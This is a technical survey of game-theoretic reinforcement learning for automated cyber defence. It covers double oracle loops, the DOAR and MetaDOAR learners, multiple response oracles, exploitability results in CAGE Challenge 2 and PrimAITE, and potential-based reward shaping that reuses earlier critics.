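$$\max_{r \in \tilde{\mathcal{R}}} \ell(\mu_B, r) \;\le\; \ell(\mu_B, \mu_R) \;\le\; \min_{b \in \tilde{\mathcal{B}}} \ell(b, \mu_R)$$

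The definition covers every reason a learner might miss a better policy, including getting stuck at a local optimum and running out of training time. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that their version of the loop, Parallel Nash Memory, converges to such a pair. A bigger budget can let a learner search more policies and so rule out more possible improvements.

Their loop stops when the two sides' gains add up to zero or less. This works if every new response is at least as good as the policies already in the table, but a bad training run can produce a worse one. If the attacker's new policy gains 0.4 and the defender's new policy does 0.5 worse than its current mixture, the sum is negative and the loop stops despite the attacker's improvement. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* avoids this by testing each side separately.

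The worked example could come to a false stop in round 3. The defender's mixture of D1 and D2 loses 4 in that round, and the only improvement left for either side is A3, which would raise the loss to 4.4. If the attacker's learner never finds A3, neither side adds a strategy, and the loop stops with a measured gap of zero.

| What the learners miss | Final probabilities of D1, D2, D3 | Loss when the loop stops | True worst-case loss |
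|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| A3 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 4 | 4.4 |
| D3 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 4.33 | 4.33 |

Missing A3 also means that the measured bounds no longer contain the value of the full game. Both bounds equal 4, while the true value is 4.05. $\overline{v}_k$ is guaranteed to be an upper bound only when it is computed from the most damaging attacker in the full set.

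If a weak defender learner never finds D3, the final mixture is worse than it could be, but the loss of 4.33 is still that mixture's true worst case. An analyst who wants a reliable worst-case figure should therefore give the attacker extra training.

Oliehoek and colleagues also derive the same guarantee as *Online Double Oracle* for learners that always come within $\epsilon$ of the best response. In the example with A3 missing, $\epsilon$ is 0.4, but calculating it requires the exact best response. Nobody has that in a network simulator, so the theorem doesn't provide an error bar there.

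Repeating the training with new random seeds provides some evidence. If $m$ independent runs have all failed to find an improvement, a 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that one more run would find one is $1 - 0.05^{1/m}$. This limit is 63% after three failures and 45% after five, and getting it below 5% takes 59 failures. It applies only to that learning method at that budget, and a different method might find an improvement at once.

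### Wright's attack-graph experiments

Wright's work on attack-graph games was an early use of repeated deep reinforcement learning in security. His two graphs have 29 and 30 nodes, and each node is a capability the attacker could gain, such as a login on a server. At each of a game's ten steps, the attacker can attack any set of nodes it can reach, and the defender can protect any set of nodes, which evicts the attacker from them. The attacker sees which nodes it holds, while the defender sees only noisy alerts.

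The attacker earns rewards for holding certain goal nodes, and both sides receive penalties for their actions. The attacker's penalties don't benefit the defender, so the game isn't zero-sum. Wright therefore needed an equilibrium solver for general-sum games instead of the linear program, and his attackers maximised their own reward, which isn't quite the same as maximising the defender's loss.

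His learners were deep Q-networks. Such a network estimates the action value $Q(s, a)$, which is the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $R$ is the reward received and $s'$ is the next situation. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random exploration during training.

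On the 29-node graph, the defender can choose from $2^{29}$ sets of nodes to protect, or about 537 million, which is too many for a neural network to have an output for each. Wright had the network build the set one node at a time. It picks a node, receives the set so far as input, and then picks another or passes. The defender's network then needs only 30 outputs, one for each node and one for passing. After each pick, the simulator also has a 10% chance of ending the selection, which favours choosing the most valuable nodes first.

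Each run started with 50 hand-written defender strategies and 8 hand-written attacker strategies from earlier research. In each round, each side trained a new network for 700,000 steps (a million for the defender on the 30-node graph). A run stopped after the first round in which neither side found an improvement.

The learners kept finding improvements for many rounds. Nine of the ten runs stopped after 21 to 70 rounds, and the tenth was still running after 82. In one run on the 30-node graph, the attacker's first learned policy gained 73 points over the equilibrium of the hand-written strategies. In the same run, the defender's learner failed to find an improvement in rounds 16 and 19, but it found one in rounds 17 and 18 and again just after round 19. Both sides failed in round 23. A single failed response is therefore weak evidence that a side has run out of improvements, partly because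 the opponent's mixture keeps changing.

Wright acknowledges that an unlucky seed could end a run too soon. He suggests requiring three to five failures per side before stopping, but didn't do this because he judged that false stops weren't a problem with well-chosen training settings. His pilot runs had produced 20 or more rounds of improvements in each game. That shows the learner usually works, but not that the final failure in each run was genuine. Repeating the training would also have taken a long time, since one round took 21 to 32 hours and a run of 20 to 30 rounds took about 25 to 40 days.

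He also measured how much each round's equilibrium strategy fell short of the final one. On the 30-node graph, the shortfall was generally small and shrinking after the first half of a run, which suggests that stopping a few rounds early would make the strategy only slightly worse. But this measure uses the run's own final strategy as the benchmark, so it doesn't account for policies that the run never found.

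Pooling strategies from separate runs gives a harder test of each learned policy. For the 30-node graph, Wright combined 109 attacker and 182 defender strategies, while the final table of any single run had at most 35 attacker and 89 defender strategies. He then scored each learned policy against the equilibrium of the combined game, which could include opponents that the policy's own run had missed.

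He used this test to compare the basic loop with his history-aware variant. The variant first trains a network against the current mixture, then trains it for another 400,000 steps against a blend of current and earlier equilibrium mixtures, weighting older mixtures less. It saves four snapshots and keeps the one with the best combined score against current and past opponents, provided that snapshot still improves on the current equilibrium. In nearly every run, the variant's policies came closer to matching the combined equilibrium than those from any run of the basic loop.

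The extra training and the choice of snapshots could also explain this advantage. In Wright's training records, the last tenth of a basic training run added only 3.6 points on average on one graph and 0.5 on the other, so more training alone probably wasn't the cause. He concluded that practice against older opponents was the most likely explanation, but did not run an experiment to isolate its effect.

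### DOAR and actions that cover many devices

Wright's defender chose only which nodes to protect. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) introduces a more detailed simulator, in which one action may combine a type of operation, a set of devices, an exploit and an application. It also introduces a learning method for this simulator called Double Oracle with Actor Response Ascent (DOAR).

The case study imitates Volt Typhoon, a campaign of state-sponsored intrusions into US critical infrastructure. The simulated network starts with 10 devices and can hold 20, and devices join or leave at random. The attacker begins with 40% of the active hosts compromised and five devices of its own. It can probe for new devices or exploit known ones. The defender can clean a device, upgrade its software, scan for anomalies, block connections, or save and restore the network's state. The defender's reward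 is based on the work the devices complete, minus penalties for compromise and for its own actions.

DOAR starts from an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a list of continuous numbers. A standard decoder splits the list into blocks (one for the operation, one for the devices and so on) and takes the largest number in each. Because it chooses each part without checking how well the parts work together, it easily gets stuck on a poor combination. DOAR instead searches for an action using the critic, a network that estimates $Q(s, a)$ for a complete action.

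1. For each device, list every combination of operation, exploit and application that targets that device alone, plus the option of doing nothing.
2. Score every candidate with the critic.
3. Keep the $K$ highest-scoring candidates for the device. The experiments used $K = 5$.
4. Draw one of them with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ was 0.5, and lower values favour the top candidate more strongly.
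5. Merge the draws into one joint action that targets every device whose draw was something other than doing nothing.

If each device has 42 combinations, 10 devices require 430 critic evaluations, whereas scoring every combination on every non-empty set of devices would require nearly 43,000. The difference grows exponentially with the number of devices.

Lanier and Vorobeychik call this a critic-guided coordinate-ascent beam search and acknowledge that it can miss actions that help only in combination. The published procedure scores every device separately and doesn't rescore the merged action, although the name suggests that each choice builds on the previous ones. If two infected servers keep reinfecting each other, for example, cleaning either one alone achieves nothing, so the search may leave both infected even though cleaning both would solve the problem.

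The merge also limits each joint action to one type of operation. When the draws differ, the procedure takes the type with the highest index number, so even if the best choice is to clean one device and upgrade another, both get the same treatment. DOAR can still be useful inside double oracle, because any response that beats the current mixture moves the loop forward. But these restrictions shrink the set of policies the learner can find, so the loop stopping is weaker evidence that no better response exists.

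The payoffs below are for the equilibrium attacker that DOAR found. The preset defender scans every 7 days and resets everything every 30 days. In the zero-day version, the attacker also has an exploit that the defender doesn't know about, drawn from a distribution that both sides know.

| Defender | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff, zero-day version | Defender's payoff, zero-day version |
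|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAR | 1,328 | −14.7 | 612 | −32.4 |
| No defence | 1,274 | −38.4 | 954 | −108.4 |
| Preset | 840 | −442.2 | 780 | −1,500.1 |

The DOAR defender gets the best score of the three in both versions, but in the version without a zero-day, the attacker's payoff is slightly higher against it than against no defence. The preset defender limits the attacker's payoff to 840 but greatly lowers its own score. Both results are possible because the game isn't zero-sum and the defender is protecting its productivity as well as its devices. In a separate experiment, Lanier and Vorobeychik found that the defender tends to stop defending as the value of work rises. The zero-day version gives work a hundredth of its usual weight, which may be why the DOAR defender reduces the attacker's payoff there.

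The learned attacker scores 1,328 against the DOAR defender, while random attacks score 1,085 and doing nothing scores 971. The idle attacker still scores because it starts with compromised machines. Against the preset defender, which follows an ordinary maintenance schedule, random attacks score 1,044 and the learned attacker only 840. DOAR trained its attacker against the defender's equilibrium mixture, and the resulting strategy wasn't a best response to that schedule. DOAR beats a few simple alternatives in these comparisons, but a stronger learner might still find a large improvement against its final mixtures.

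### MetaDOAR and networks of up to 10,000 devices

DOAR still evaluates every device at every step, which becomes slow on large networks. MetaDOAR adds a learned filter that picks a few devices and lets DOAR search only those. Lanier and Vorobeychik tested it on simulated networks of up to 10,000 devices.

The filter describes each device $i$ by a fixed random code that identifies it, its number of connections, and flags for whether it is visible and whether the attacker owns it. A small neural network turns this description into a vector $z_i$. Another turns the player's current observation $o$ into a vector $h(o)$ of the same length. The device's relevance score is

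$$\text{score}(i \mid o) = z_i^{\top} h(o) + c$$

where $c$ is a learned constant. The filter keeps the $k$ visible devices with the highest scores, where

$$k = \max\{1,\; \alpha \lceil \log_{10}(\max(10, M)) \rceil\}$$

for a network of $M$ devices. With $\alpha = 1$, the setting in the main experiments, $k$ is 3 for 1,000 devices and 4 for 10,000. DOAR then runs its search on those devices alone.

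During training, the filter adjusts its scores so that the average score of the selected devices predicts the reward at that step. When the reward is high, the scores of all the selected devices tend to rise, including any that contributed nothing. Because the target is the immediate reward, a device whose protection helps only later may get too little credit. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe the rule as a heuristic and do not claim that it converges.

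MetaDOAR also avoids repeating critic evaluations by storing up to 50,000 action values. It looks them up by device, action and a rounded version of $h(o)$, so similar situations share an entry. When an action changes a device, MetaDOAR deletes the stored values for that device and its direct neighbours. It also discards entries after a set time, empties the store periodically, and recomputes 1% of the values it retrieves as a check. A stored value can still be wrong if a change in a more distant part of the network affects the action's true value.

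A theorem limits how much the filter can cost. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the true value of an action against the fixed opponent mixture, $\mathcal{A}(s)$ the full set of actions and $S(s)$ the actions that survive the filter. The loss from filtering in state $s$ is

$$\Delta(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(s)} Q^*(s, a) - \max_{a \in S(s)} Q^*(s, a)$$

If this never exceeds $\Delta_{\max}$, the filtered policy's total return is within

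$$\Delta_{\max} + \gamma \Delta_{\max} + \gamma^2 \Delta_{\max} + \dots = \frac{\Delta_{\max}}{1 - \gamma}$$

of the best response. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, a loss of up to 0.1 per step could add up to 10. The theorem assumes that the policy always picks the truly best surviving action, so it leaves out errors in the critic and in the stored values. It also assumes that the player can reconstruct the relevant state from its observations, and it averages over the opponent's actions at each step, which loses the hidden draw at the start of the episode. Nobody has measured $\Delta_{\max}$, so the theorem doesn't say how close MetaDOAR gets to a best response in practice.

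The experiments compared MetaDOAR with DOAR, two multi-agent versions of PPO (IPPO and MAPPO) and three hierarchical methods (HAGS, H-MARL Expert and H-MARL Meta). All ran inside the same double oracle loop for the same number of training steps. The scores are average player utilities per device at equilibrium.

| Devices | Devices kept by the filter | DOAR | Best of the other five | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
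| 10 | 1 | 24.88 ± 24.86 | 50.01 ± 25.00 (H-MARL Meta) | 51.52 ± 23.49 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 2.27 ± 0.63 (MAPPO) | 2.97 ± 0.04 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.996 ± 0.245 | 0.96 ± 0.21 (MAPPO) | 1.50 ± 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.070 ± 0.020 | 0.070 ± 0.020 (HAGS) | 0.140 ± 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 0.007 ± 0.001 (H-MARL Meta) | 0.010 ± 0.002 |

MetaDOAR has the highest average at every size, although at 10 devices its lead is far smaller than the error bars, which come from only two random seeds. Lanier and Vorobeychik tuned the baselines at 10 devices and kept the same settings for the larger networks, which may have hurt the baselines' performance there. MetaDOAR's practical advantage is clearer, because it still ran in a scaling test with 20,000 devices, where the multi-agent methods ran out of memory.

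Letting the filter keep more devices doesn't seem to improve utility much. On a network of 1,000 devices, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 increases the number kept from 3 to 15 but barely changes utility, from 138.7 to 138.9. Raising it to 50 keeps 150 devices and lowers utility slightly, to 135.1. Perhaps only a few devices matter at any moment in this simulation, or perhaps the search can't make good use of the extra choices.

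The utility scores are also hard to interpret because they average the attacker's and the defender's payoffs. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe the game as zero-sum, but the payoffs they measured can't be, because their average would then always be zero. A higher average could come from a better defender, a better attacker, or a pair that does less damage to each other, and they report no equilibrium gap that would distinguish these cases. A more direct test of the learners would be to train every method against the same fixed opponent mixture, with the same training budget, and compare the payoffs of the resulting policies.

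## Using several learning methods on each side

Multiple response oracles (MRO) build that kind of comparison into double oracle. In every round, several learning methods train policies for the same side against the same frozen mixture, and any of these policies can enter the payoff table. Palmer and colleagues introduced MRO to evaluate the growing number of open-source learned defenders in one framework. Their paper also proposes a form of reward shaping to shorten the training runs.

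PSRO can be used with different learning algorithms. *PoolFlip* (2025), which presents a multi-agent environment for cyber defence, gives PPO and deep Q-networks as examples of algorithms that can supply the approximate best responses. An analyst running PSRO would normally choose one algorithm for each side. With MRO, the analyst can run both and choose policies based on their simulated payoffs.

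### One round of the algorithm

Suppose the defender has $J$ learning methods and the attacker has $K$. Each round has these steps, although implementations can differ in which policies they keep in step 4.

1. Solve the restricted game, which gives the mixtures $\mu_B^k$ and $\mu_R^k$ and the restricted value $v_k$.
2. Train each defender method separately against $\mu_R^k$. This produces $J$ new defenders, $b_k^1, \dots, b_k^J$.
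3. Train each attacker method separately against $\mu_B^k$. This produces $K$ new attackers, $r_k^1, \dots, r_k^K$.
4. Test every new policy in fresh episodes against the mixture it trained on, and keep those that improve on $v_k$.
5. If neither side has a policy to add, stop and return the two mixtures.
6. Otherwise, simulate the new policies against all of the opponent's policies, old and new, and go back to step 1 with the larger table.

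The loop therefore stops only when

$$\max_{j}\,\big(v_k - \ell(b_k^j, \mu_R^k)\big) \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{i}\,\big(\ell(\mu_B^k, r_k^i) - v_k\big) \le 0$$

This extends the stopping rule in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* from one new policy per side to several. The loop continues if at least one method on either side succeeds.

The methods can use different network designs, kinds of memory and training algorithms. Each only has to train in the shared simulator against opponents drawn from a mixture, and return a policy the simulator can run. Within a round, the methods don't train against each other's new policies. If a genetic algorithm finds a new attack, a PPO defender can't train against it until the next round, and then only if the attack has nonzero probability in the new equilibrium.

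Keeping only the improvements in step 4 can discard a policy that would soon be useful. In round 3 of the worked example, D3 lost 4.5 against the attacker's mixture while the defender was losing 4, so the analyst would discard it under this rule. One round later, after A3 had entered the game, D3 was the defender's best response. If a second defender method had proposed D3 in round 3 and the analyst had kept it anyway, the loop would have finished in round 4 instead of round 5. However, keeping every policy requires more simulation, since the analyst must test each extra one against all the policies on the opposing side.

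In *AI vs. AI*, an October 2024 poster on this work, Miles calls the result a weighted ensemble of defence agents, with sampling weights from the Nash equilibrium. Only one policy acts in any episode, whereas in the ensembles in the CAGE 2 results, several policies vote on each action.

### What a second method can add

Let $\tilde{\mathcal{B}}_j$ be the set of policies that defender method $j$ is able to find with its budget. The best response available to the defender is now the best in any of these sets:

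$$\min_{b \,\in\, \tilde{\mathcal{B}}_1 \cup \dots \cup \tilde{\mathcal{B}}_J} \ell(b, \mu_R) \;=\; \min_{j}\; \min_{b \in \tilde{\mathcal{B}}_j} \ell(b, \mu_R)$$

Against a given attacker mixture, the union of methods does at least as well as its best member. The final mixtures still form only a resource-bounded equilibrium, as Oliehoek and colleagues defined it, but the resource bound is looser because an improvement goes unfound only if every method misses it. This guarantee against a fixed mixture doesn't extend to whole runs. Adding a method changes the policies in the table, which changes the mixtures that both sides train against next, so an MRO run that stops early could still end with a worse defender than a single-method run.

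A second attacker method that finds A3 would prevent the false stop in the worked example. The loop would continue, the defender would find D3, and the loss would settle at its true value of 4.05.

Different learning methods miss different policies because they search differently. PPO improves one policy in small steps and can get stuck where no small step helps. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned attacker from the telecoms company BT that at first kept repeating the same action. BT fixed this by gradually lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps. A genetic algorithm instead keeps a population of policies, scores each over whole episodes, and makes the next generation from random variations of the highest scorers. It needs no critic, so a critic's errors can't affect its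 training. However, it uses only the total score, so it doesn't learn which action in an episode earned it.

A method that scores whole joint actions might also find the combinations that DOAR's device-by-device search misses.

Some evidence for mixing methods comes from another project in the programme that funded MRO. According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), the company illumr trained four reinforcement-learning algorithms in CAGE Challenge 2, including PPO and two types of deep Q-network, using both ordinary gradient training and a genetic algorithm. The genetic versions trained faster and generally performed slightly better. In a follow-up, double deep Q-networks, which are designed to avoid overestimating action values, coped better than PPO with attackers they hadn't met in training. This would be useful to the field because most of the single-network CAGE 2 entries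 used PPO, but the newsletter gives no scores.

Kiely and colleagues also found that different algorithms within the same class learned diverse strategies. Even two similar methods may therefore be worth running together, although a policy that behaves differently from the others is not necessarily better against the current mixture.

Extra computing time is sometimes better spent repeating the stronger method than adding a second one. Suppose method 1 finds an existing improvement in 60% of its runs and method 2 finds it in 30%. Two independent runs of method 1 find it 84% of the time, compared with 72% for one run of each. But if method 1 can never find the improvement, repeating it is useless, while one run of each still succeeds 30% of the time. An analyst can't tell in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to spend part of the budget on a different method, even if that method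 is usually weaker.

A team that wants a credible robustness figure should add learning methods for the attacker before the defender, because only a missed attacker makes the reported worst case too low.

### Comparing published defence methods

*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) calls CAGE Challenge 2 the most popular benchmark for learned defence and notes that researchers have published many methods for it. But the challenge itself ranks defenders only by how they perform against its scripted attackers.

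In each round of an MRO game, every defender method trains against the same attacker mixture, so the analyst can compare their losses directly. Each method's policies then stay in the table, where later attackers can learn to exploit them. A defender also faces attackers that learned to beat other methods' policies, which may reveal weaknesses that attackers trained against its own policies didn't find.

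An analyst can enter published work into this game as a trained agent or as a training method. A trained agent becomes a fixed row in the table, so it can't respond when an attacker learns to beat it. A training method can respond because it produces a new policy every round. The results for an agent could differ a lot from those for the method that trained it. Testing a method requires its training code, so the number of open-source methods limits how broad the comparison can be.

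Some defenders can enter the table only as a fixed row. Frazer-Nash describes a defender built on GPT-4 that chose its actions from text descriptions of the situation, with no training on the task. It won every episode in PrimAITE and 90% in a simulator of a ship's control systems. Because it has no training procedure, it can't learn a response to a mixture of attackers, but an analyst could still add it to the table and train attackers against it.

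The same applies to the strategy that *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies* defines as optimal for CAGE 2. The paper models CAGE 2 as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one decision-maker acts on incomplete information. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* that such models don't explicitly represent an attacker with its own observations and actions. To represent one, their survey recommends Markov games, which give each player its own actions and rewards. A policy that is optimal in the one-player model is a best response to the attacker behaviour built into that model, but a different attacker might still beat it.

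The comparison also depends on how the analyst divides the training budget. A method that runs quickly but needs many episodes looks worse when all methods get the same number of simulated steps than when they get the same computing time. A method with carefully chosen settings can also beat a better one with default settings. The results apply to only one simulator. Miles, Farmer and colleagues list comparison between environments as an open difficulty for their programme, and MRO doesn't remove it, since every payoff in the table has to come from the same game.

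### Reading the equilibrium weights

Ranking the learning methods by the total probability the solver gives their policies can be misleading. For example, the equilibrium of the earlier two-by-two game is one quarter Defender A and three quarters Defender B. Suppose another learning method produces Defender B2, whose losses are identical to B's.

| Defender | Loss to direct attacker | Loss to sweeping attacker | One equilibrium | Another | A third |
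|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| B2 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

All three mixtures lose 25 to either attacker, and so does any other way of dividing the 0.75 between B and B2. The game therefore has infinitely many equilibria, and the one the solver returns may depend on an arbitrary detail such as the order of the rows. A ranking based on the first equilibrium would put B's method far ahead of B2's, even though their policies are interchangeable.

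Choosing the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly makes the answer reproducible. B and B2 then get 0.375 each, so B's weight halves only because a second method found the same policy.

Tiny differences in payoffs can move equilibrium weight from one near-duplicate to another. If B2 loses 30.1 and 20.1, it is only 0.1 worse than B against each attacker, but its equilibrium weight is zero. If simulation error makes those losses look like 29.9 and 19.9, B's entire weight of 0.75 moves to B2.

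A policy can also get zero weight despite being the safest one to use alone. If we add a Defender C that loses 26 to either attacker, it gets no probability in any equilibrium, because the best mixture of A and B loses only 25. But C is the better choice for an organisation that can deploy only one policy, because A can lose 40 and B can lose 30. The equilibrium weights apply only if the defender can draw a policy at random for each episode and keep the draw secret.

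A better score for a single policy is its loss against the attacker's equilibrium mixture. In the example, the attacker plays each attack half the time, so A, B and B2 all lose 25 and C loses 26. Duplicates get equal scores, and C is only one point behind. But A also gets the same score as B despite A's much larger worst-case loss, so an analyst should report the worst-case loss as well.

An analyst can find out what a method contributes to the final mixture by removing its policies and solving the game again. In the game with A, B and B2, removing only B or only B2 leaves the loss at 25, because the other takes its place. Removing both raises the loss to 40, so the defender needs at least one of them, even though each looks unnecessary when removed alone.

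### Measured exploitability in CAGE 2 and PrimAITE

BAE Systems developed MRO after a three-month project that trained attackers against fixed defenders in CAGE Challenge 2. The attackers learned through a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier tasks before harder ones, and they threatened the defenders more than the challenge's own scripted attackers did. Frazer-Nash reports that the challenge's winner was highly exploitable when the attacker's strategy varied. The follow-up project assumed that a defender can't keep learning once deployed, and used MRO to make the defender robust before deployment.

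Miles gives exploitability before and after MRO in two simulators. All the figures rest on approximate best responses.

| Simulator | Attacker's learning method | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

Miles describes these as reductions of 132% and 81%. The two simulators score episodes differently, so the much smaller numbers for PrimAITE don't mean its defenders were safer.

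True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker that finds nothing better can keep its current mixture and gain exactly zero. The measured figure uses the attacker that training actually found, $\hat{r}$:

$$\hat{E}_B = \ell(\mu_B, \hat{r}) - \ell(\mu_B, \mu_R) = E_B - \delta$$

Here $E_B$ is the true exploitability and $\delta$ is how far $\hat{r}$ falls short of the best response. Since $\hat{E}_B = -12.50$ and $E_B \ge 0$, the shortfall must be at least 12.50 points, ignoring simulation error. If the attacker's current mixture is a restricted equilibrium, a copy of any policy in it would have scored zero, which is better than the PPO run did.

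The negative figure is therefore evidence of a failed search. For example, if the current attackers lower the defender's score by 60 points per episode and the new one lowers it by 47.5, the measured exploitability is −12.5. If an undiscovered attack would lower the score by 80, the true exploitability is 20. Miles describes the CAGE 2 result as "red unable to win", but in this example the attacker can still do 60 points of damage with its existing strategies.

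The initial figure of 39.52 is more reliable because training produced an attacker that achieved that gain. The two figures suggest that MRO removed weaknesses that a PPO attacker could originally find. Part of the drop could also come from the current attackers being stronger, which leaves a new attacker less to gain. Miles doesn't report the losses themselves, which would let readers separate these effects.

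The PrimAITE result is less dramatic but more informative about the final defender. The genetic algorithm still found an attacker that gained 0.0036, so the true exploitability is at least that high, again ignoring simulation error. It could be higher, because Miles reports only one attacker method for each simulator. A PPO attacker in PrimAITE, or a genetic one in CAGE 2, might have gained more.

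The poster gives no error bars or number of training runs. It also has no results for ordinary double oracle with a single method per side, so the improvement could come mostly from the double oracle loop itself rather than the extra methods. Testing this would require running the single-method version with the same total training budget, then using the same set of learners to attack all the final defenders.

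## Speeding up training with earlier value functions

In the basic double oracle loop, every new response starts as a neural network with random weights. Before a new defender can exploit the latest attacker mixture, it has to learn that losing a server is worse than losing a user machine, that Remove fails against root access, and that an intruder on the enterprise subnet will soon threaten the operational server. Every earlier defender learned the same things, since only the attacker mixture changes between rounds.

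Training is slow because an Impact comes long after the mistakes that allowed it. Critics from earlier runs have already learned much of the connection between the two, but the double oracle loop normally keeps only the finished policies. Palmer and colleagues reuse the old critics to give a new learner immediate feedback on whether its position has improved or worsened.

### Extra reward that cancels out

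Extra rewards for apparent progress can speed up learning, but a learner may then pursue those rewards instead of the goal. Palmer and colleagues cite agents that circled a goal because they were rewarded for approaching it, and simulated footballers that stopped trying to score once they were rewarded for passing. A cyber defender rewarded for every machine it repairs could learn to let attackers compromise machines so that it can repair them.

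Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. It uses a function $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, which rates how good each state is. When the network moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner receives its usual reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor used in training. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted total of these extra rewards is

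$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

Each step subtracts what the previous step added, so everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of the final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also shows. Shaping therefore preserves both the best policy and the amount by which any other policy falls short of it. Preserving that amount matters here because learned responses are only approximate.

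*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits the condition on final states to Grześ (2017). Without it, the return includes $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, a bonus for finishing in a state with high potential. The condition is easy to get wrong in CAGE 2, where an episode stops after a set number of steps. The training code has to count the last potential as zero, whatever state the network is in. In a task that never ends, the $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ term shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded.

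Ng, Harada and Russell proved the original result in 1999, along with a converse that *Robusta* (2021) restates. If an extra reward does not have this form, then for some environment and original reward, every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is suboptimal without it. A hand-made bonus may still be harmless in a particular game, but there is no guarantee that it will be.

### A machine that falls and is repaired

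Take a single machine with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(\text{clean}) = 0$ and $\Phi(\text{compromised}) = -4$. When the attacker compromises it, the shaping reward is $0.9 \times (-4) - 0 = -3.6$. When the defender repairs it on the next step, the shaping reward is $0.9 \times 0 - (-4) = +4$. The repair comes one step later, so the discounted total is

$$-3.6 + 0.9 \times 4 = 0$$

The defender also gains nothing by delaying the repair. Each step that the machine stays compromised adds a shaping reward of $0.9 \times (-4) + 4 = 0.4$, but if the defender waits one step before the repair, the total is $-3.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.81 \times 4$, which is again zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that single steps around a cycle can earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping. The defender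 still incurs the ordinary penalties for the attacker's access and for any Restore, so letting the machine be compromised is as bad as it was without shaping.

A plain bonus of 4 for each repair would add $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ to every such cycle, which more than offsets the 1-point penalty for a Restore.

### Old critics as the potential

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using an estimate of the optimal value function $V^*$ as the potential. Shaping changes the optimal action values to

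$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

If $\Phi$ equals $V^*$, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one. On average, the learner could then identify a mistake from the next reward instead of waiting for an Impact.

Nobody has $V^*$ for a network simulator, but after several rounds of double oracle there is a collection of critics that approximate something like it. Palmer and colleagues combine them using the side's current mixture. If $V_k$ is the critic that trained with policy $k$, and $\mu(k)$ is that policy's probability in the mixture, then

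$$\Phi(s) = \sum_k \mu(k)\, Z\big(V_k(s)\big)$$

The function $Z$ standardises each critic's estimates by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Without this step, a critic trained against a destructive attacker would dominate the sum, because it predicts larger losses everywhere. Suppose one critic has weight 0.75 and its estimate for a state is 1.2 standard deviations below its mean, while another has weight 0.25 and its estimate is 0.4 standard deviations above its own mean. The potential is $0.75 \times (-1.2) + 0.25 \times 0.4 = -0.8$. A constant $\tau$ scales the whole shaping term.

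These critics can be misleading because each one learned the value of its own policy against the opponents of its own round. A critic from a round dominated by a direct attacker like B-line may rate compromised machines off the direct route as harmless, but a sweeping attacker like Meander uses them as footholds for the next stage of the attack. The new attacker may also regularly produce states that were absent from the old critic's training, and the critic's estimates for those states are close to arbitrary.

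The proof holds however bad the potential is, because the cancellation doesn't depend on the potential's accuracy. But accuracy does affect the speed of learning, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. With a fixed training budget, slower learning means a worse final policy. A poor potential can therefore shrink the set of responses a learner can find, even though it doesn't change the true best response. This is a particular concern when training the attacker, because a potential built from old attacks may steer exploration away from new ones.

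### Changing the potential, and seeing only part of the network

An analyst might want to update $\Phi$ as the new critic improves. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the potential depends on time as well as state:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

where $t'$ is the time of arrival in $s'$. The terms still cancel, provided each step subtracts the same number that the previous step added. Suppose the machine in the example falls, which costs 3.6, and the code then updates its potential from −4 to −6 before the repair. If the repair step uses the new figure, it pays 6, and the cycle earns $-3.6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 1.8$. The code has to remember the old −4 to keep the total at zero.

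Further extensions have been less reliable. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method that converts any reward into a potential that also depends on the action. Researchers later showed that this method could change the optimal policy and proposed fading out the extra reward before training ends.

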